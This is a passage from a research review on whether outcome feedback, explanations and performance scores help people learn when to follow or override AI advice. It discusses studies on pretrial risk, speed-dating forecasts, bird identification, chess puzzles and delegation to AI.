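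A related experiment suggests that people need signs to be very reliable to learn from them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants tried to predict an AI's decisions from its explanations, with feedback on 20 training cases. When the explanations were always correct, participants as a group did better than chance from the seventh case onwards. When 85% or fewer were correct, the group's average was never clearly above chance during training. Participants predicted the AI's answers, not whether those answers would be right, but the result resembled that of the assembly-line game in that slightly unreliable signs made learning much harder.

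### When outcomes are hard to predict

In most practical forecasting tasks, no cue identifies the AI's errors as clearly as a small circle. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested feedback on two such tasks. In one, 1,156 people estimated the risk that defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date. In the other, 732 people estimated the risk that borrowers would default on a loan. Each person made 40 forecasts and earned more for smaller squared errors.

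Green and Chen randomly assigned participants to six groups. One group worked alone, and the other five saw a statistical model's forecast. One of these five also learned the true outcome after every case. The other four saw the forecast as a plain number, as a preset answer they could change, after making their own forecast, or with an explanation.

Four of the five groups with the model's help made reliably better forecasts than people working alone, but the group that also received outcome feedback did not. No group adjusted its reliance on the model according to how well the model performed.

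The defendant task left participants little to learn. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model averaged 0.803 and participants averaged 0.768. About 32% of the defendants in the sample broke the terms of their release. Someone who estimated a 30% risk for every defendant would have scored about 0.78, better than the average participant and only slightly worse than the model.

A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a risk forecast was good. Suppose the model gives ten defendants a 30% risk and this figure is exactly right. Three of them will still break the terms, and each will look like an error by the model. A user who searches these cases for a common feature may find one, but it will not help with the next defendant. Participants faced the same difficulty with the honours rule in the experiment by Arkes and colleagues.

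The study does not show that feedback made people perform worse. The feedback group did not outperform people working alone, but testing for harm would require comparing it with the group that saw the same plain forecast without outcomes.

### Feedback and speed-dating forecasts

Ahn and colleagues also used forecasts of uncertain events in their speed-dating study. They ran the same experiment twice, with 800 people from one online platform and 711 from another. Each time, they randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and to see either no explanation of the AI's forecasts or one of two kinds of explanation. Everyone judged the same twelve couples, the first two for practice. The AI's forecasts were about 79% accurate on couples outside its training data.

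Both experiments showed users whether the couple had gone on a second date, but only the first also showed the user's forecast and the AI's, with a score for each. If the user had forecast a 51% chance of a second date, the AI had forecast 72%, and the couple did meet again, the user saw a score of 0.76 for themselves and 0.92 for the AI.

Feedback made people rely on the AI more in both experiments, raising the weight they gave its advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first and 0.27 in the second. Accuracy improved less. Ahn and colleagues measured it by absolute error, the distance between the final forecast and the outcome, where a second date counts as 100% and no second date as 0%. Feedback reduced this error by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.05 in the second, where the reduction could easily be due to chance. The scores on the screen may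 have helped people in the first experiment, but the participants and the rest of the interface also differed between the two.

To find out why the extra reliance brought so little accuracy, Ahn and colleagues looked at how people moved their forecasts:

| Final forecast | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the AI's forecast (weight above 1) | 8.48% | 21.34% |
| Away from the AI's forecast (weight below 0) | 3.17% | 6.57% |

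When users received feedback, more than a quarter of their final forecasts fell outside the range between their first forecast and the AI's, compared with about 12% without feedback. The average weight of advice therefore rose at least partly because people went further than the AI recommended.

The outcomes may have encouraged this. A couple either meets again or does not, so the outcome shown to users is always 0% or 100%. Whenever the AI's forecast is on the right side of 50%, a more extreme forecast would have been closer. A user who sees this several times could reasonably conclude that the AI's forecasts are usually on the right side but too close to 50%.

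Ahn and colleagues conclude that going beyond the AI's forecast and contradicting it both harmed accuracy and cancelled part of the benefit of greater trust. Their data are less clear about going beyond it. The average improvement over the first forecast grew as the weight of advice rose towards 2 and shrank only above that, so by this measure, moving somewhat beyond the AI's forecast helped.

### Bolder forecasts or better ones

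That measure has a flaw, because absolute error rewards extreme forecasts. Suppose a couple has a 70% chance of a second date. Someone who answers *q* has an expected absolute error of

0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q

The expected error falls steadily as *q* rises, so the best answer is 100%. A person who honestly answers 70% has an expected error of 0.42, while a person with the same knowledge of the couple who answers 100% has an expected error of 0.30.

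Squared error avoids this problem because its expected value is lowest when people state their true belief. Ahn and colleagues used it to pay participants, who could earn 50 cents per couple, minus 50 cents times the squared error. They also reanalysed their results with squared error and with the square root of the error, which rewards extreme forecasts even more than absolute error does. The table compares the three measures, with the two experiments combined. Negative effects mean feedback reduced error.

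| Measure | Expected error if the answer is 70% | Expected error if the answer is 100% | Effect of feedback (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of error | 0.63 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Absolute error | 0.42 | 0.30 | −0.10 to −0.14 |
| Squared error | 0.21 | 0.30 | about 0 |

The range for absolute error reflects different rules for excluding couples on which the user and the AI nearly agreed. Feedback seems to help more on measures that reward boldness more. With squared error the effect disappears (P = 0.92), and the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.09 to an increase of 0.08. So feedback made forecasts bolder but did not improve them on squared error, the measure that determined participants' pay. Participants made more very big errors, which offset any gain from moving towards a better forecaster.

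Ahn and colleagues give a similar explanation for the difference between the measures. It supports their point that more trust does not necessarily improve accuracy, but it also weakens the claim that feedback improved performance. Participants had little incentive to avoid extreme answers. If a couple had a 70% chance, answering 100% instead of 70% cost a participant 4.5 cents on average.

A better test of whether people learned to tell the couples apart would not depend on how extreme their forecasts are. The researchers had planned to use such a measure, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a person gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen couple that met again than to one that did not. They replaced it with absolute error because ten couples per person were too few for a stable result. With feedback, the area under the curve was higher in the first experiment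 and, if anything, lower in the second, with no clear effect overall.

### After misplaced trust

Ahn and colleagues also examined what people did after following the AI had made their forecast worse. They tested whether the weight a person gave the AI on one couple could be predicted from the weight they gave it on the previous couple and how its error there compared with the error in their own first forecast. With feedback, people gave the AI less weight after following it had made their forecast worse. Without feedback, their reliance showed no such drop, as expected, since they could not know that the advice had been bad.

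People who received feedback also made larger errors on the next couple after trusting the AI had backfired. Ahn and colleagues interpret this as users losing the benefit of an AI that was, on average, more accurate than they were. But only part of the increase can be a reaction to the outcome, because people without feedback showed the same pattern at a bit more than a quarter of the strength, though this fell just short of significance. Something other than feedback probably contributed, such as differences between people or between couples.

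Participants saw the couples in random order, so bad advice about one couple did not predict bad advice about the next. Someone who had learned which advice to reject would become more careful with couples that resembled the one the AI got wrong. A person who gives less weight to the advice about whichever couple comes next is reacting to the latest error, like someone who abandons a rule after one failure even though it is right 70% of the time.

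Weight of advice measures how much people rely on the AI's advice, regardless of whether that advice is correct, so the study's main result cannot show a change in people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

### Agreement with right and wrong advice

The most direct test would randomly assign people to see outcomes or not, then report how often each group agreed with right advice and with wrong advice. Recent experiments that do both are very rare. Many report agreement with right and wrong advice separately, but gave every group the same feedback or varied something else.

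The table shows agreement rates from experiments published in 2025 and 2026. For the conversations with a chatbot, agreement means switching to its answer.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Steyvers, last ten cases, normal confidence scale | How confidence related to accuracy | 90% | 18% |
| Li and Steyvers, last ten cases, reversed scale | How confidence related to accuracy | 73% | 35% |
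| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 1 | The chatbot's record | 76% | 82% |
| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 3 | Feedback, record and type of advice | – | 44% with feedback, 43% without |

Only the last row compares people who saw outcomes with people who did not. The final advice there was always wrong, so the comparison cannot show whether feedback made people more selective about which advice they followed.

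In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues gave everyone feedback and found no significant difference between how often people switched to true answers and how often they switched to false ones. People whose chatbot had been right half the time were somewhat better at telling the two apart. They switched to 71% of false answers and, judging by their overall rate of 80%, to about 87% of true ones. They had seen the chatbot both succeed and fail, so they may have examined its arguments more closely. But each of these rates comes from only about 20 people, and the researchers advise caution because they found no overall advantage for true answers.

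Comparisons across AIs of different quality can be misleading here. Among participants who disagreed with the chatbot in the fourth conversation of the same experiment, pooling the always-right and always-wrong groups would give an agreement rate 60 points higher for right advice than for wrong advice. But participants only needed to learn whether their own chatbot was reliable, not to recognise individual wrong answers. Measuring discrimination in the sense used here requires comparing right and wrong advice from the same AI.

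*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) meets that condition but not the other. Its 320 participants predicted whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course, with advice from a language model. After each of 20 cases, everyone learned whether their choice had been correct. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and the gap was widest among those who saw only its prediction. In that group, 30% were more accurate than the AI.

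Feedback may not have caused this gap, since participants could also judge the cases themselves. The reported averages cover all 20 cases, so they do not show whether the gap widened as participants saw more outcomes.

People who reject wrong advice far more often than right advice may still not know where the AI tends to fail. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices learning to diagnose cancer departed from the AI's classification in 76% of the cases where it was wrong and 14% of those where it was right. The study takes this as evidence that they had come to understand the diagnostic task while using the AI. If so, they rejected bad advice because they could judge the case themselves. Peters and Scharlau found a 40-point gap between the two rates among people who received feedback only during practice.

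Other changes to how people work with an AI can also raise agreement without making it more selective. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. From one interface to another, agreement with correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and agreement with wrong advice rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. Discrimination, the gap between the two rates, barely changed, from 11.6 to 12.8 points.

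A proper test of feedback need not be especially large. Suppose the AI is right in 16 of 20 cases, and people follow 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. An experiment would then need about 115 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in discrimination, or more if people differ a lot from one another. Ahn and colleagues had several times that number, and their data could be split by whether the AI's forecast was on the right side of 50%. But all 1,511 participants judged the same ten couples, and at its usual accuracy the AI would have been wrong about only two of them, so the result would depend heavily on those two couples.

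## Feedback combined with explanations

People learn which advice to reject when a clear sign accompanies the AI's errors, and an explanation might provide that sign. An explanation shows which features of a case led the AI to its answer. If users also see whether each answer was right, they could learn over many cases which explanations tend to come with errors.

### How the two could work together

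Suppose an AI sorts photographs of birds into two species and outlines the part of each photograph it relied on. In three quarters of the photographs it outlines the beak, and its answer is right 90% of the time. In the rest it outlines the tail, and its answer is right 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 80%. A user who is right 70% of the time on both kinds of photograph would score 85% by following the AI only when it outlines the beak, and 65% by following it only when it outlines the tail.

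Someone who knows little about birds cannot tell from the outlines which of these strategies is better. If they also learned whether the AI was right each time, they would see it fail on two or three of the first five tail photographs, but on only one or two of the first fifteen beak photographs.

Explanations could also protect users from false warning signs. In the earlier example of four errors in twenty cases, there was a 60% chance that at least one of ten irrelevant features would look like a perfect warning sign. If explanations direct the user's attention to only two of those features, the chance falls to 17%.

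Users might also learn the task itself. Someone who sees the outlined beak and then the true species may learn to recognise the bird without help, and so spot wrong advice. Explanations are a less direct way to learn the task than cognitive feedback, because they describe how the AI uses the cues rather than how the cues relate to the truth.

### Explanations on their own

Explanations often make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where people's first answer differed from the AI's. Among participants with no experience of AI who saw written explanations, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong.

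In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised agreement with right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not measurably change how often people overrode wrong advice. The researchers warn against reading this as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy on their visual puzzles after participants saw the AI's answer, and again after they saw its explanation. When the AI was wrong, accuracy stayed at 33.7%. When it was right, accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%. Explanations did help in their study with law school admission questions, perhaps because readers can check a written argument.

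### A reanalysis of 74 papers

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured human-AI synergy with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If the scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.3 is a difference of three percentage points.

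People working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. They rechecked the 74 papers and found that only 10 included outcome feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who did not. A typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

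They then compared synergy in conditions with and without feedback:

| Conditions | Number of results | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

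A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right. Berger and colleagues also report Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. A value of 1 means the data are equally probable under both, and researchers usually treat values up to 3 as weak evidence.

Across all conditions, the Bayes factor for a difference between feedback and no feedback was only 2.4. The Bayes factor was 21 among conditions with explanations, where the estimated difference was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). Among conditions without explanations, the Bayes factor was 0.59, which slightly favours no difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve synergy mainly when feedback lets people learn how far they can rely on the AI. The first version, *Fostering human learning is crucial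 for boosting human—AI synergy* (2025), reported the same estimates but had "only" instead of "mainly".

The negative estimate, for explanations without feedback, is the most certain of these. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so the human-AI pairs in those experiments may not have outperformed the better partner working alone.

Always following the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate overall, gives a synergy of zero, so feedback could raise synergy from −0.31 to zero just by showing people that the AI is better than they are. Only synergy above zero would require people to know something about when the AI is right, and the data do not establish that it was above zero.

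### Other differences between the experiments

The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from just four of the papers, according to the supplement by Berger and colleagues. Any other difference between those four papers and the rest could produce the same pattern.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had 1,626 participants judge beer reviews, book reviews and law school admission questions. Guo and colleagues later used its data to separate reliance loss from discrimination loss. Bansal and colleagues had noticed that in earlier studies of explanations, the AI was usually far better than the people it advised. In one study, people identified 51% of deceptive reviews correctly, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which their AI was about as accurate as their participants.

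This choice makes synergy much easier to achieve. Suppose a user and an AI are each right 70% of the time on a two-option task, with independent errors. They disagree on 42% of cases, and if the user settles 60% of those correctly, the pair scores 74%, four points above either alone. Now suppose the user is right 60% of the time and the AI 90%. They still disagree on 42% of cases, but if the user again settles 60% of those correctly, the pair scores 79%, eleven points below the AI alone.

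In the meta-analysis, synergy depended on relative skill, averaging 0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and others that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

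Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by repeating their analysis twelve times, each time adding one of the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. The effects kept the same direction. However, the variable for relative skill records only whether the person or the AI was better. It does not distinguish an AI that is one point ahead from one that is thirty points ahead, so adding it cannot control for the advantage that closely matched pairs have.

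### Experiments that vary explanations

If feedback makes explanations useful, people who receive both should do better than people who receive only feedback. Two of the four papers allow this comparison within a single experiment, and neither found a clear benefit from adding explanations.

Bansal and colleagues found synergy in every condition, including those where participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations did not increase it. They made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with little net change. The researchers also tried explaining only the AI's chosen answer when it was confident and the alternative as well when it was not, but this did not produce a significant improvement either. The comparison was demanding because all participants could already use the AI's confidence to judge when it might be wrong.

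In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 participants to predict either people's income or whether defendants would reoffend. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an if-then rule explaining it. After each of 50 cases, all participants learned whether their choice was correct.

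Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but the rules made no significant difference to that gap or to participants' accuracy. Ten of the 100 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI, compared with four of the 100 who also saw rules. With 50 people per group on each task, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but one as large as the comparison between papers suggests should have been easier to detect.

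The later experiment by Marusich and colleagues, in which everyone also received feedback, supports the same conclusion. People discriminated best when they saw only the AI's prediction.

All participants in these experiments received feedback, so the experiments can test whether explanations add anything to feedback, but not whether feedback undoes the harm that explanations can do without it. Testing that requires varying both feedback and explanations.

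### Were ten couples enough?

In the speed-dating study, Ahn and colleagues varied both feedback and explanations. They expected feedback to work best without explanations, but found no significant interaction between the two for reliance or accuracy.

Half of the explanations in that study were bar charts of which facts mattered most to the AI across all couples, so they gave no reason to trust the AI more on one couple than on another. The other half showed which facts had mattered for the couple in question, and only these could have helped people recognize when the AI was wrong. The 95% confidence intervals for the interaction between this second kind of explanation and feedback on the weight of advice ran from −0.17 to 0.23 standard deviations in the first experiment and from −0.39 to 0.08 in the second. Feedback alone had an effect of about 0.3, so these intervals don't rule out a moderate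 interaction.

Participants also had few outcomes to learn from. Counting the two practice couples, they had seen two outcomes before the first couple in the analysis and eleven before the last. The average was 6.5, which would include only one or two errors at the AI's usual accuracy of 79%. That is too few to learn which bars on a chart tend to accompany wrong forecasts. The result is good evidence that adding explanations to feedback does not help quickly, but weak evidence about longer use.

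More cases alone may not make explanations helpful. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, participants could see about 8 errors by the income AI or 15 by the reoffending AI, and the explanations still did not help. Those errors may have been unrelated to the rules on the screen. Berger and colleagues examined three studies with data on individual cases and found that participants learned to agree more with a better-performing AI only where informative signals were available.

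They also point out that most papers report only average performance over all cases. If people need twenty cases to learn, an average over thirty mostly reflects their performance before they learned, so the estimated benefit of feedback could be too low. This is a reason to analyse later cases separately, but differences in skill and task could still distort the comparison between papers.

### Learning from labelled examples

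In *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) studied whether people learn a task while an AI advises them. They had 100 people identify four species of black bird. Participants took an eight-question test, classified 16 photographs with an AI's advice, and took another test. The researchers selected the photographs so that half of the advice was wrong.

Half of the participants saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw photographs of the species the AI had named, and the most similar photographs of a different species. Nobody received outcome feedback during the 16 cases, but every example photograph was labeled with its true species. Participants who saw the examples could therefore compare the bird they were identifying with birds of known species, and could learn something true even when the AI's advice was wrong. Explanations such as outlines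 or bar charts don't include true labels.

Participants with examples got an average of 0.63 more questions right on the second test than on the first, while the others got 0.19 fewer. The difference was significant (p = 0.04), but the researchers had excluded as an outlier one person with examples who got five fewer questions right on the second test. Including that person would reduce the difference from 0.82 to about 0.70 questions, and it would no longer be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

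When the advice was wrong, participants kept a correct first answer 74.6% of the time with examples and 64.9% without. When the advice was correct, they gave up a wrong first answer for it 66.0% of the time with examples and 57.8% without. Neither difference was significant.

Schemmer and colleagues then tested whether examples improve reliance by increasing learning. People who learned more were better at rejecting wrong advice, but overall no better at accepting right advice. They conclude that learning the task is one way to achieve appropriate reliance.

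The evidence for the second link in this chain is weaker than for the first. The researchers randomly assigned the examples, but not how much each person learned, and attentive people may both learn more and reject more wrong advice. When the researchers analysed the two groups separately, the link between learning and rejecting wrong advice was significant only among people who had seen no examples. Among people who had seen examples, learning was associated with accepting more right advice, with borderline significance (p = 0.05).

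### What participants could have known

A person can make a poor decision because they used information badly or because they never had it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that an experiment can show that people used information badly only if an ideally rational participant could have worked out the best response. Such a participant needs to know the options, how the researchers will score each choice, and how the AI's advice and the features of a case relate to the truth.

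One paper examined 46 studies of decisions with AI advice. In 39 of them, the decisions had a correct answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best response in at least one condition, and 7 did so in every condition. Just 7 used the same rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers.

In one of their invented examples, researchers ask people to decide whether to book each of 20 flights, with advice from an AI that predicts delays. The researchers tell participants that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are delayed. Participants also see a confidence score without learning exactly what it measures, and they get no feedback. Those who see explanations follow more wrong advice, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance, even though a perfectly rational participant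 could not have worked out from this information when to reject the advice.

Berger and colleagues use this argument to suggest that research on human-AI synergy has been too pessimistic. The argument changes how to interpret the estimate of −0.31 for explanations without feedback. Many of those participants may have had no way to know that the AI was better than they were, so the estimate is poor evidence that they reasoned badly. It still fairly describes how the human-AI pairs performed, and Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that one condition leads to better decisions than another even if the experiment doesn't meet their standard.

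Outcome feedback can supply some of the missing information by showing participants how advice relates to the truth. Hullman and colleagues warn that participants learn very little from a single case, so an experiment that relies on feedback for this needs many cases. Feedback can also contradict the instructions. Many researchers tell participants the AI's accuracy on a large test set, then show them a small selection from it on which the accuracy is different. Participants who see the outcomes have to decide which figure to believe.

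## Feedback that also scores the user

A user who knows exactly how accurate an AI is can still be wrong about whether to follow it. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the user 70%, but the user believes they are right 85% of the time. This user will keep their own answer in every disagreement and score 70%, ten points lower than if they always followed the AI. Seeing more of the AI's results would not help, because the user has misjudged their own accuracy. Outcome feedback can correct that misjudgment too, since each true answer also shows whether the user was right.

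### What one outcome shows about both

The table shows how a Bayesian user would change their estimates of their own accuracy and the AI's after one case of a two-option task. The user starts with the correct estimates, 70% for themselves and 80% for the AI, and gives each the weight of ten imagined cases. The frequencies assume that the user's errors and the AI's are independent.

| First answer and advice | How often | Estimate of self | Estimate of AI | AI's lead |
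|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the case | – | 70.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 points |
| Both right | 56% | 72.7% | 81.8% | 9.1 points |
| Both wrong | 6% | 63.6% | 72.7% | 9.1 points |
| Only the AI right | 24% | 63.6% | 81.8% | 18.2 points |
| Only the user right | 14% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0 points |

When both are right or both are wrong, the two estimates move together, so only disagreements change the AI's lead much. Disagreements make up 38% of cases. The AI is right in 63% of them and the user in only 37%, although the user is right 70% of the time overall.

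Users may find this hard to believe, because the AI gave the same answer in most of the cases they got right. In Sieck and Arkes's jury experiment, even people who had received feedback greatly overestimated how often they were right when they disagreed with the equation.

If the user is right with probability *a* and the AI with probability *b*, the AI's chance of being right in a disagreement is

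b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

This is above 50% whenever *b* is larger than *a*, so a user who knows nothing about the particular case needs to know only which of the two is more accurate to choose between their answers. The user's confidence in a particular answer can reverse that choice. If the same user is right 95% of the time when they feel sure, and the AI is right on 80% of those cases, the AI is right in only 17% of their disagreements on those cases.

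It takes many cases to learn whether the user or the AI is more accurate. Over 20 cases, the AI should get two more right than the user, but the user still has about a 29% chance of doing at least as well as the AI. Over 100 cases, that chance falls to about 6%.

### Which estimate people act on

According to the "confidence versus trust" hypothesis, people follow a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this with 80 students who sorted faulty products from intact ones. On their own, the students were right about 81% of the time. They then worked with an automated aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Everyone practised with feedback, and half continued to see "you were right" or "you were wrong" after each of the 200 decisions that followed.

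These verdicts made students follow the aid more closely, and the increase did not differ significantly between the good aid and the poor one. With the good aid, accuracy was about 89% with feedback and 84% without. With the poor aid, it was about 79% in both groups, slightly lower than when students worked alone. (The percentages are conversions of the sensitivity scores in the study, and assume that students made both kinds of error equally often.)

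The results did not support the hypothesis. Students' confidence after working alone did not predict how closely they later followed the aid, and their trust in the aid after practice predicted this only weakly. Feedback did not change trust, and it raised confidence instead of lowering it, although by then students were rating decisions they had made with the aid's help. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that students saw the aid as a teammate and so gave some weight to both its judgment and their own, regardless of which was better.

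Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, came to the opposite conclusion. In their experiment with chess puzzles, people's confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions.

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* gives some support to the idea that people compare the system's accuracy with their own. Participants matched faces with the help of a simulated recognition system. The more accurate they thought the system was relative to themselves, the more they gained from using it (a correlation of 0.27). But their estimate of the system's accuracy alone predicted the gain almost as well (0.25).

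### Blaming oneself for the AI's errors

The chess experiment also shows how feedback can mislead people about themselves. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence*, describe the procedure. 100 people who knew the rules of chess each solved 30 puzzles:

1. The player chose a move.
2. The AI suggested either the best move or the seventh best, which was always a bad one.
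3. The player chose a final move.
4. A message said whether the final move was advantageous or disadvantageous.
5. The player rated their own ability and the AI's.

For one group, the AI made good suggestions 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time in the last 10. The other group had the poor AI first.

The software also evaluated each player's first move, but players never saw the result. Someone who gave up a good move for the AI's bad one learned only that the final move was bad. In a two-option task, they could have worked out that their first answer was right, but in chess the first move might have been just as bad, so the player could easily blame their own poor play.

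Chong and colleagues found that people often wrongly blamed themselves, and that this could start a vicious cycle in which they lost self-confidence and accepted more suggestions from an AI that was performing badly. Telling people whether the first move was right might have prevented this, but the experiment did not test that.

The same research group also studied people designing trusses, the frameworks that support roofs and bridges. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, designers' self-confidence fell when the AI's accuracy changed, whether it got better or worse. In this task, designers' confidence in themselves and their confidence in the AI both affected whether they accepted its suggestions.

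### Whether people learn how accurate they are

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) tracked both estimates over a longer series of outcomes. Eighty people judged whether images with a 51 to 49 color split contained more orange or more blue. An automated assistant gave a recommendation on each of 300 images, and after each decision participants saw the right answer and whether they had been correct. Over six blocks of 50 images, the assistant's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Every ten images, participants rated how far they could trust the assistant and how confident they were in their own abilities.

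Neither rating changed significantly from block to block. The group that started with the accurate assistant trusted it more throughout the experiment, and self-confidence was similar in both groups. Trust had fallen in earlier work without feedback, so Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback kept it stable here. They could not test this, because every participant received feedback.

Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's, but this does not show that they learned anything about it. Someone who follows 80% of the recommendations regardless of their quality would score 50% in the worst block and 80% in the best. The flat trust ratings are still surprising, because students in the ship experiments changed their estimates when the adviser's accuracy changed. Those students estimated the chance that the adviser would be right about the next ship, which is more specific than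 whether they could trust it. Holland and Neyedli's participants also saw each recommendation before answering, so the feedback never showed them how well they would have done alone.

Even people who know their overall accuracy may not know which answers to doubt. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that each white blood cell was of a type associated with cancer. They saw the true answer after each of the first 100 cells and a summary score after every 50. They were on the right side of 50% for about 69% of the cells, yet nearly half their estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%.

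Participants then judged another 100 cells and saw an AI's prediction after each one instead of the true answer. In a final test without the AI or feedback, only one of three groups had become more realistic in its confidence. This group had seen an AI that was right 94% of the time but stated its predictions cautiously. Its members became less certain overall, but they were no better than the other groups at telling which cells deserved more certainty. The paper cites earlier research finding that outcome feedback does not improve calibration. Its own experiment had no group without outcome feedback, but it shows that people can remain far too sure of themselves after seeing 100 true answers.

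Telling people whether they were right was more useful in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, where people judged which of two texts a human had written. Average confidence was about the same with and without feedback, but people without feedback did worse than chance when they felt most certain. Those who received feedback did much better when equally certain. However, higher confidence did not significantly predict accuracy in the feedback group, so feedback seems mainly to have corrected mistaken certainty.

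Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that users' self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and that immediate feedback on whether the users' own decisions were correct reduced this effect.

Correcting people's view of their own performance may not change how they use an AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an AI. A tutorial with feedback on their performance made their self-assessments significantly more accurate but did not significantly improve their reliance. The tutorial also showed them one of the AI's mistakes, which may have lowered their trust in it just as they became less sure of themselves.

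### Deciding when to delegate

Users need to know their own abilities even more when they must decide whether to hand a case to an AI before seeing its answer. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* that people delegate badly because they cannot tell what they know from what they don't.

In the manuscript of that paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, participants classified 100 images, each with ten possible answers, and could delegate any of them to an AI that was right on 77%. They scored 74%, not significantly more than the 72% scored by people working alone. When the AI instead passed its lowest-confidence images to people, the combined score was 87%. People delegated more of the images they felt unsure about, but on difficult images their certainty was almost unrelated to how hard the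 image was.

In another experiment with 289 people, about half saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after each image. This group delegated 12.4% of images to the AI and scored 54.4%, while the group without feedback delegated 12.0% and scored 53.4%. Neither difference was significant, and feedback did not make people's certainty a better guide to how difficult an image was. In both groups, at least half of the participants delegated no more than one image in 100, although they could have scored 77% by delegating all of them.

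These participants were much less accurate than those in the earlier experiments, and Fügener and colleagues note that other researchers also found poorer performance on the same online platform during the Covid pandemic. If many participants were not paying attention, the experiment is weak evidence of what careful users would learn. But a hundred comparisons between the user and the AI do not guarantee that people will notice which is better.

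### Scores side by side

A running comparison saves users from remembering who was right in each case. Davis and Kottemann (1995), in *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task*, tested a version of this with 157 people who could use a simple rule to plan production. People without any help underestimated the rule and did far worse than it would have done. Those who saw how their results compared with what the rule would have achieved came to think it more useful, used it more and performed better.

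Some participants also received a description of the rule's benefits. The description made people follow the rule more on two measures, but it improved performance only among those who had not seen the comparison. People may find their own missed gains more convincing than a general statement that a rule works well.

Showing users only their own scores has had less effect. In their second dot-motion experiment, Liang and colleagues told 162 students that an algorithm was right 70% of the time and let them request its advice. After each block of 80 items, some students saw their own scores on the easy and hard items. Overall, these scores did not change how often students requested advice. But among students who had practised only on easy items, those who saw their scores requested advice on 15% of items, compared with 24% for those who did not. Liang and colleagues suggest that the students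 used the scores to follow their own progress instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

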